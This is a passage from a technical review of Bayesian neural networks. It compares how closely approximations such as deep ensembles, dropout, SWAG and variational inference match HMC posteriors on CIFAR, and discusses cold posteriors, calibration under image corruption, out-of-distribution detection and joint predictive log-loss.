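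| Deep ensemble | 88.8% | 0.339 | 0.028 | 0.100 |
| Weight-averaged ensemble | 88.5% | 0.372 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Dropout ensemble | 90.8% | 0.301 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| HMC | 67.4% | 1.205 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble | 62.8% | 1.477 | 0.157 | 0.298 |
| Weight-averaged ensemble | 61.9% | 1.526 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| Dropout ensemble | 68.5% | 1.167 | 0.124 | 0.222 |

On CIFAR-10, HMC's ECE is 0.059, twice that of the deep ensemble. The likely cause is underconfidence, since averaging hundreds of networks that disagree lowers confidence. Sampling error cannot explain an ECE this high, because with 15 bins a perfectly calibrated network of the same accuracy would have an expected ECE of at most 0.009. A perfect approximation of the posterior would have the same ECE as HMC, and so would be less well calibrated than the deep ensemble.

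If so, scaling HMC's predictions with a temperature below 1 would improve ECE and log-loss but move the predictions away from the exact predictive distribution.

Log-loss does better in this table, ranking the three ensembles in the same order as total variation on both datasets. HMC also has a lower log-loss than the deep ensemble, so getting closer to HMC should usually lower a method's log-loss. But the dropout ensemble has a lower log-loss than HMC on both datasets, so a ranking by log-loss would place it above the posterior it is supposed to approximate.

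Three ensembles are too few to establish a pattern. Balabanov and colleagues also chose the dropout rates to match the HMC results, so the dropout ensemble's closeness to those results shows that a match is possible, but not that dropout approximates posteriors well without a reference to tune against. On their toy problems, which used two-dimensional data and a network with two small hidden layers, dropout ensembles did worse than ordinary ensembles.

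### Whether HMC converged

These distances measure closeness to the exact posterior only if HMC sampled it properly. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within a single chain. $\hat R$ is close to 1 when the chains all explore the same region, and larger when each chain is stuck in its own region, because pooling then adds variance.

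$\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. Most $\hat R$ values for the weights were small, but some were very large, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space. An earlier draft of the study concludes that HMC mixes well in its predictions but not in its parameters.

Poor mixing in weight space may be harmless. A layer with 16 interchangeable units has about 20 trillion equivalent arrangements, and a sampler does not have to visit them all. For predictions, each chain only has to find the same variety of functions.

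The total variation of 0.074 between one chain and the other two is more worrying. On an image where the samples disagree strongly about two classes, the probability of one class might have a standard deviation of 0.3 across samples. If all samples were independent, averages over 240 and 480 of them would typically differ by about 0.02 on such an image. The samples disagree much less on most CIFAR-10 images, so the average difference over the test set should be smaller still. The observed 0.074 therefore means that successive samples are strongly correlated, or that the chains cover partly different sets of functions. $\hat R$ also cannot detect a region that all three chains missed.

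The large differences in the table are probably reliable. Variational inference is 0.026 further from HMC than SGLD is, and a single network is further still. The 0.005 difference between SGLD and the deep ensemble is much smaller than the uncertainty in the reference.

### Cold posteriors

An accurate posterior is useful for prediction only if the exact posterior predicts well. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it did not. They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier with a carefully checked minibatch sampler, and the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. The predictions improved a great deal when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

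$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

They called this a cold posterior. At $T = 1$ it is the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero all the probability concentrates at the highest peak, leaving a single network. This temperature changes which networks enter the average, whereas the one in temperature scaling changes the probabilities after averaging. A common variant applies the power only to the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, not to the prior.

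At $T = 1/10$, the formula counts both the prior and every training image ten times. Nothing in Bayesian theory justifies this if the model is right. Wenzel and colleagues therefore asked, if the true posterior is poor, "what is the use of more accurate approximations?" This is the most serious objection to judging methods by their closeness to HMC.

### Augmentation, curation and misspecification

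The HMC study answered part of the objection. At $T = 1$, HMC predicted better than deep ensembles and showed little sign of a cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the 2020 study's code without data augmentation, and the effect disappeared.

Augmentation can produce the effect because training miscounts the images. Suppose training averages the log-likelihoods of $K$ altered versions of each image, as ordinary training does in effect. If the versions were as informative as $K$ separate images, the correct log-likelihood would be the sum, which is $K$ times the average, and sharpening the likelihood with $T = 1/K$ would restore it. If the versions were exact copies, the average would already be correct. Real crops and flips are in between, so some sharpening is justified, but less than $T = 1/K$ gives. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*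 (2022) accounts for the correlations between versions and proves that a tempered posterior approximates the correct one and equals it in simplified settings.

The lack of a proper likelihood under data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models in which augmentation has a proper likelihood, and the effect persisted.

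Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the cold posterior effect comes from the way people assembled datasets such as CIFAR-10. Suppose that $S$ people label each picture independently, and the curators keep only the pictures on which all of them agree. The probability that a kept picture has label $y$ is then proportional to $p(y \mid x, w)^S$. With two classes, three labellers and a probability of 0.8 for one label, agreement raises that label's probability to 0.985. Each kept label counts as roughly the evidence of three ordinary ones, so a model that counts it once gives the data too little weight. A temperature of about $1/3$ on the likelihood corrects this. The explanation fits the evidence from CIFAR-10H that official CIFAR-10 labels behave more like majority votes than like one person's answer.

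Noci and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested several explanations for the cold posterior effect separately. Artificial curation of controlled strength produced the effect, but a real curated dataset did not show it. Data augmentation was sufficient to produce it but not necessary. A badly chosen prior could also produce it alone. They concluded that the effect is unlikely to have a single cause in practice and did not expect a simple fix.

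Misspecification of the prior or the likelihood is the broadest explanation. The usual Gaussian prior on weights is chosen mainly for convenience and can imply strange beliefs about functions. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), priors with heavier tails reduced the effect in some experiments, and a likelihood that correctly models label noise removed part of it. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a misspecified model can make the posterior either overfit or underfit, and that sharpening helps only if it underfits, meaning it follows the training data too loosely.

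The explanations share this condition, since averaging over augmented copies and counting a consensus label once both give the data too little weight. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) similarly concludes from the earlier work that there are several causes, but that all seem to involve underfitting or overestimating the noise in the training labels.

### Cold posteriors that come from the approximation

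Sharpening the posterior by lowering its temperature can also help an inaccurate approximation when it would not help the exact posterior. The 2026 study *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* examined this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on two simpler image datasets. It left out data augmentation so that augmentation could not cause any benefit from sharpening. It combined several approximate methods with four families of priors and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.0000001, with three random seeds for each combination.

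The method of approximation made a large difference to the scores, which included log-loss and ECE, while the family of priors made little difference to any of them. Mean-field variational inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and the Laplace approximation behaved inconsistently. Among methods that train a set of networks and push them apart, temperature had a clearer effect on those that separate the predictions than on those that separate the weights. The study has no exact posterior to compare with, so it doesn't show how much of each effect comes from the approximation. But HMC showed little cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, though with a different network, which suggests that much of the effect in variational inference is due to the method.

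The same study cites a finding, also from 2026, that mean-field variational inference can overestimate the variance of predictions, which sharpening would correct. This can happen even though the method usually gives individual weights too little variance. Suppose that a prediction depends on the sum of ten weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and that the data measure this sum with a noise variance of 0.01. In the exact posterior, each weight still has a variance of 0.90, but the sum has a variance of only 0.010 because an increase in one weight is offset by decreases in others.

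The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent how their errors offset each other. Its best fit gives each weight a variance of 0.0099, about 90 times too small. But the variances of independent weights add, so the sum of the weights has a variance of 0.099, ten times too large.

*Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) reports such an overestimate on a network with six parameters, where variational inference gave wider uncertainty than HMC and missed the correlations between parameters. This could also be one reason variational inference was so far from HMC on CIFAR-10, though a network with hundreds of thousands of weights may behave differently.

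The 2026 study advises practitioners to choose the approximation carefully and tune its temperature on validation data before working on the prior. This is sensible advice for improving predictions, but following it means giving up the exact posterior as the target, because practitioners then use a validation score to choose the width of the distribution over weights, as was done for SWAG in the regression.

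### Reference samplers in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 samples remain the usual standard for networks of this size. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes full-batch HMC as the gold-standard reference and says that approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially. The samples are public, so researchers can measure a new method's agreement and total variation against them without repeating the 60 million epochs, as long as the method uses the same network without augmentation.

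Researchers can compute much better references for small models. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) compares its method with four chains per task, each with 250,000 or a million retained samples. On 30 other tasks whose exact posterior has a formula, the error of such chains was negligible compared with the differences between methods. The three CIFAR-10 chains, by contrast, contain 720 samples in total and differ visibly from one another.

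HMC samples are not always a good reference for the exact posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) compares sequential Monte Carlo with many parallel HMC chains on CIFAR-10, and in one setting the HMC chains were more accurate, at 90.80% against 90.12%. But these chains took a single step per trajectory, whereas Izmailov and colleagues used about 70,000. The comparison shows that such short chains can make good predictions, but without evidence that the chains have converged, a method's closeness to them would not show that it is close to the posterior.

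## Whether scores on the CIFAR test sets carry over to changed images and joint predictions

Researchers usually measure ECE, log-loss and closeness to HMC on the standard CIFAR test images, which come from the same collection as the training images. But people often want Bayesian uncertainty for situations these images do not cover, such as when pictures are blurred, when they show something outside all the classes, or when someone has to decide which new pictures to label. The standard scores are useful in these situations only if the methods that do well on the test set also do well in them.

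### Corrupted copies of the test images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that corrupt photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Some imitate the noise of a camera in dim light or the blur of a moving camera. Others add snow, fog or compression artefacts, or change the contrast. The main benchmark uses ImageNet, but they also released a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-100-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-100 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provided four extra corruptions, so some papers average over 15 corruptions and others over 16 or 19. They discourage training on the corruptions because the aim is to measure how well a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

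A corrupted image keeps its label, so researchers can compute ECE and log-loss as usual. A method whose confidence falls as much as its accuracy will keep a low ECE. Sampling error matters less than on clean images because ECE on badly corrupted images is often above 0.1. With 15 bins and 10,000 images, a perfectly calibrated network would have an expected ECE of at most about 0.015, even at 50% accuracy.

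### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift, meaning a difference between training and test images. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 80 altered test sets, made by applying 16 corruptions at five severities each. The deep ensemble had ten networks, and dropout and variational inference averaged 128 predictions per image. Two other methods needed less computation because they applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. They tuned every method by its log-likelihood on held-out clean images.

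The table gives log-loss and then ECE. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the altered test sets exceeded. (The published table labels the larger log-loss quartile as the 25th percentile, which looks like a slip.)

| Method | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 / 0.127 | 2.356 / 0.288 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.871 / 0.049 | 1.685 / 0.180 |
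| Last-layer dropout | 1.086 / 0.136 | 2.275 / 0.292 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1.158 / 0.135 | 2.352 / 0.275 |
| Variational inference | 0.823 / 0.064 | 1.628 / 0.187 |
| Dropout | 0.771 / 0.034 | 1.684 / 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.653 / 0.037 | 1.543 / 0.110 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe. The methods had similar, low ECEs at low severities, so the clean results did not predict how much they would differ under severe corruption. The deep ensemble still performed best, and five networks were enough for most of its advantage. Its size does not seem to explain this advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption.

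Ovadia and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling does much worse than methods that represent uncertainty about the weights as the shift grows. On CIFAR-10, it is clearly much worse only than the deep ensemble. At the upper quartile, the temperature-scaled network does about as well as dropout on both log-loss and ECE, and far better than the two last-layer methods. It also achieves more than four fifths of the ensemble's improvement over the single network in log-loss, but only about three fifths in ECE.

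The ranking of the methods below the ensemble also varied between datasets. On corrupted ImageNet images, dropout had a higher median log-loss than a single network (3.046 against 2.912) but a much lower ECE (0.043 against 0.102). On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling fitted on clean data worsened the median log-loss from 0.788 to 0.829.

Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with ResNet-18 networks and ensembles of four, using only the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C.

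| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.176 |

The single network classifies more than half of the images correctly, but its log-loss is higher than the 2.303 of a uniform guess because its confident mistakes raise the loss by more than its correct answers lower it.

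Both scores rank these four methods in the same order as on clean images, so the standard test set predicted the order here but not the values. Disagreement among its members probably explains part of the deep ensemble's advantage. This disagreement rose almost fivefold from 0.037 on clean images, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction where the members are least reliable. BatchEnsemble's members still hardly disagreed. But the deep ensemble's ECE of 0.206 is about 30 times its value on clean images, so its stated confidence is unreliable at this severity.

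### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Digital corruption is artificial, so testing on different photographs is also useful. Maddox and colleagues scored their CIFAR-10 networks, without retraining, on STL-10, a dataset with similar classes but a different distribution of images. Each cell gives log-loss, then ECE.

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.6528 / 0.2149 | 1.4790 / 0.1758 | 1.1308 / 0.1561 |
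| SWA | 1.3993 / 0.2082 | 1.3552 / 0.1739 | 1.0047 / 0.1413 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1.4082 / 0.2089 | 1.2228 / 0.1646 | 0.9706 / 0.1371 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 1.2258 / 0.1719 | 1.0700 / 0.1312 | 0.9340 / 0.1241 |
| SWAG | 1.1402 / 0.1463 | 0.9706 / 0.1110 | 0.8710 / 0.1017 |

SWAG has the best scores on STL-10 with all three architectures. For each architecture, the methods' accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, so the differences in score come mostly from how confident the methods are. With WideResNet, SWA had a lower log-loss than SWAG on CIFAR-10 and almost the same ECE, so someone choosing by those scores would have picked SWA. On STL-10, however, SWA's log-loss is 0.134 higher than SWAG's.

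Temperature scaling helped SWA little here. The WideResNet was already close to calibrated on CIFAR-10, so the temperature fitted there must have been close to 1 and could not correct overconfidence that appeared only on other images. This is the best evidence on CIFAR that sampling weights can provide a benefit that a fitted temperature does not.

One weakness of the STL-10 test is that Maddox and colleagues scored all ten classes, including monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks. Monkeys make up a tenth of the test set, so if a network gets every one wrong with an average confidence of 0.7, they add about 0.07 to its ECE. Some of SWAG's advantage may therefore come from lower confidence on an unfamiliar class, which is useful but differs from staying calibrated on new pictures of familiar classes. The results for the two larger architectures also have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests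 a single run each.

### The exact posterior on corrupted images

If weight uncertainty helps on changed images, the most accurate samples from the posterior might help most. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by applying their HMC samples to CIFAR-10-C and averaging the results over 16 corruptions and all severities.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | Fall in points |
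|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Cyclical SGLD with momentum | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |

On corrupted images, HMC lost far more accuracy than any other method, falling to the accuracy of a single network it had beaten by six points. Its log-likelihood was also poor on most corruptions. The ECE results were mixed, so someone who checked only calibration could have missed the problem.

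Cyclical SGLD with momentum made the predictions closest to HMC's on clean images, and it too lost more accuracy than plain SGLD on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that an approximate Bayesian method that does well on corrupted images may be approximating the posterior badly. Variational inference doesn't fit this pattern, because it is further from HMC than SGLD is and also less accurate on corrupted images. A method's distance from HMC therefore seems to be a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

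They looked for a cause with a small network on MNIST. HMC and SGD were about equally accurate on clean digits, but HMC's accuracy fell much faster as noise increased. At one noise level, the SGD network was nearly 60% accurate and a single HMC sample only about 20%. They attribute this to each HMC sample fitting the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging hundreds of samples makes up for the poorer fit on clean images but not on noisy ones. When they cooled the posterior to a temperature of 0.001, HMC became about as robust as SGD. They expected cooling to help on CIFAR-10-C too but did not test it.

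Later in 2021, Izmailov and other co-authors published a more specific explanation. In MNIST, the pixels near the corners have a value of zero in almost every training image. The weights attached to them always multiply zero, so the training data contain no information about these weights and their posterior is as wide as their prior. Noise makes these pixels non-zero, and every sampled network then adds its own random amount to the signal. With 100 such pixels, weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, this added amount has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 × 1 = 1, which can easily swamp the real signal. Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay shrinks any weight that the data do not constrain.

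CIFAR photographs have no pixels that are always black, but neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The training data therefore only weakly constrain the combinations of weights that respond to fine differences between neighbouring pixels, and noise consists of such differences. This explanation also fits the cooling experiment, because cooling sharpens the prior along with the likelihood. At a temperature of 0.001, the unconstrained weights have a standard deviation about 32 times smaller. A narrower prior would shrink them too, but it would also restrict the weights that the network needs, which may be why changing the prior's width did not close the gap in the MNIST experiment.

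### Rankings that change with the task

David's experiments test the same methods on three tasks: classifying clean CIFAR-100 images, classifying CIFAR-100-C images, and telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers in the SVHN dataset. For the last task, a detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the entropy of the predicted probabilities is high. The table reports the detector's area under the ROC curve, measured on five trained networks, while the CIFAR-100-C columns use three.

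| Method | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy | CIFAR-100-C: log-loss / ECE | Detecting SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 47.1% | 2.776 / 0.234 | 0.849 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 47.1% | 2.390 / 0.118 | 0.870 |
| Dropout | 47.5% | 2.554 / 0.172 | 0.780 |
| Tubular Laplace | 47.3% | 2.464 / 0.118 | 0.867 |
| Deep ensemble | 50.9% | 2.292 / 0.114 | 0.862 |
| Last-layer Laplace, linearized | – | – | 0.903 |

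The temperature-scaled network has slightly worse log-loss than the tubular method and dropout on clean images, but better log-loss than either on corrupted images. The deep ensemble has the best log-loss on both sets of images.

The ranking of methods on detection is almost the reverse of their ranking on clean images. The linearized last-layer Laplace approximation, which had by far the worst scores on clean images, is the best detector, and dropout, which did well on clean log-loss, is the worst. The four methods between 0.849 and 0.870 are too close to rank, since most of these values have a standard deviation of about 0.02 across networks.

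Calibration can change without affecting detection, because the area under the ROC curve depends only on how a method ranks images by uncertainty. Halving the entropy of every prediction would leave the ranking and the area the same, but could change ECE a great deal. In a two-class problem, temperature scaling never changes which of two images has the higher entropy, so it cannot affect detection. With 100 classes it can change the order somewhat, which may explain the small rise from 0.849 to 0.870.

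Results for detecting SVHN images are similarly uneven. In the 2026 CIFAR-10 study by Zamyatin and colleagues, dropout had better clean scores than a single network but was no better at detecting SVHN (0.884 against 0.893), while the deep ensemble was best on everything and scored 0.924 for detection. In another experiment, HMC, which handled corrupted images poorly, beat the deep ensemble at detection by 0.881 to 0.853, though two methods designed for the task reached 0.967 and 0.991.

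Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes and measured how well the entropies of its predictions separated those classes from the other five. They name SWAG and dropout as the best methods, but in their results ordinary SGD (3.14) scored between SWAG (3.31) and dropout (3.04). SWA scored lowest, at 1.68, although on all ten classes it had better log-loss and ECE than SGD.

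Methods that are underconfident on clean images can also score well on corrupted ones. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) compares versions of the linearized Laplace approximation with an ensemble, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. On clean images, the ensemble had the best log-likelihood, and a version of linearized Laplace with a compressed curvature matrix was so uncertain that it did worse than a single network. That version did well on sufficiently corrupted images because it was always too uncertain. A sampling-based version did slightly better there and also beat the ensemble. A method's rank on CIFAR-100-C therefore depends partly on underconfidence that hurts it on clean images. Reporting whether confidence is above or below accuracy on each test set would show this, but few papers do so.

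### Both scores judge one image at a time

ECE and log-loss use only the probabilities for each image separately. Two models can assign the same probabilities to every image but different probabilities to their errors occurring together.

Suppose two pictures show the same unfamiliar breed of cat or dog. Model A averages two networks. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for both pictures, and the other gives it 0.1 for both. Model B is a single network that gives "cat" 0.5 for both. Both models therefore assign "cat" 0.5 for each picture, so their single-image scores are identical. But model A gives "both are cats" a probability of (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41, and model B gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

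The difference matters once someone labels one of the pictures. If the first turns out to be a cat, Bayes' rule raises the weight of model A's first network from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that the second picture is a cat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Model B's probability stays at 0.5 because it treats the pictures as independent. Under model A, a label is therefore useful, but a second label for the same breed is less useful than the first. Someone who chooses ten images to label by single-image uncertainty alone could get ten pictures of the same animal.

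A joint score can tell the two models apart. For a batch of $\tau$ images and $S$ sampled sets of weights, the joint log-loss is

$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ \prod_{i=1}^{\tau} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_s)\Bigr).$$

The formula multiplies across images first and averages over weights afterwards. With $\tau = 1$ it reduces to the ordinary log-loss of one image.

| True labels | Model A | Model B |
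|---|---|---|
| Both cats, or both dogs | 0.892 | 1.386 |
| One cat and one dog | 2.408 | 1.386 |

Model A scores better if the two pictures always share a label, but if the labels are independent coin tosses, model A averages 1.650 and model B scores better. A model's joint score therefore depends on whether it correctly predicts which uncertainties are correlated.

Averaging limits an ensemble's loss less effectively on batches than on single images. On one image, the loss of an ensemble of $S$ members exceeds that of its best member by at most $\ln S$, and the best member can differ from image to image. On a batch, the same limit holds only relative to the member that does best on the whole batch. If one member gives the true classes of two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01 and 0.9, the ordinary log-losses of the average add up to 1.575, since each true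 class gets a high probability from one member. The joint log-loss is 4.711, because neither member gives both true classes a high probability.

Temperature scaling after averaging does not help with joint predictions either, because it adjusts the averaged probabilities for each image and does not specify how predictions for different images depend on one another. To get a joint prediction from a calibrated ensemble, one has to apply the temperature to each member before averaging.

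### Tests of joint predictions

*The Neural Testbed* (2021), by Ian Osband and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for evaluating joint predictions. It uses a randomly generated neural network to produce artificial classification problems, then scores methods on single inputs ($\tau = 1$) and on batches of ten ($\tau = 10$). *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, after tuning, most Bayesian methods were statistically indistinguishable from one well-tuned ordinary network on single inputs but differed significantly on batches of ten.

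The same paper then tested the methods on decision problems using Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible model at random, acts as if it were true, and learns from the result. Performance on these problems was highly correlated with the quality of the joint predictions. The single-input scores barely differed between methods, so they could not have been used to predict which method would make better decisions.

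*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes the epinet, a small network that is attached to an ordinary one and takes a random vector as an extra input. Changing the vector changes the predictions, and using the same vector for a whole batch gives one joint draw. On the testbed, the epinet made better joint predictions than the other methods with less computation, while all of them did about equally well on single inputs. The testbed's problems are small and artificial, and some have very little training data. Uncertainty about the weights should matter most when data is scarce, so the differences may be smaller for a network trained on 50,000 photographs.

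Ten random CIFAR test images usually have little to do with one another, so knowing one label hardly helps predict the next, and the joint score adds little to the ordinary one. Osband and colleagues address this with dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and fills the batch with repeats of them, so dependence between the predictions affects the score. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* applies this method to CIFAR-100, where ensembles did well on single images but poorly on joint predictions, matching the weakness in the two-member example.

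*Sampling-based inference for large linear models* (2022) reports the opposite strength for linearized Laplace: its uncertainty was well calibrated jointly as well as on single images. The method draws samples instead of computing a full covariance matrix, which lets it keep the correlations between predictions even for ResNets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper recommends the method for active learning (choosing which data to label next), but its two main experiments are image classification and the reconstruction of scans. Testing whether a better joint score leads to better choices of CIFAR images to label would take a separate experiment that counts how many labels each method saves.
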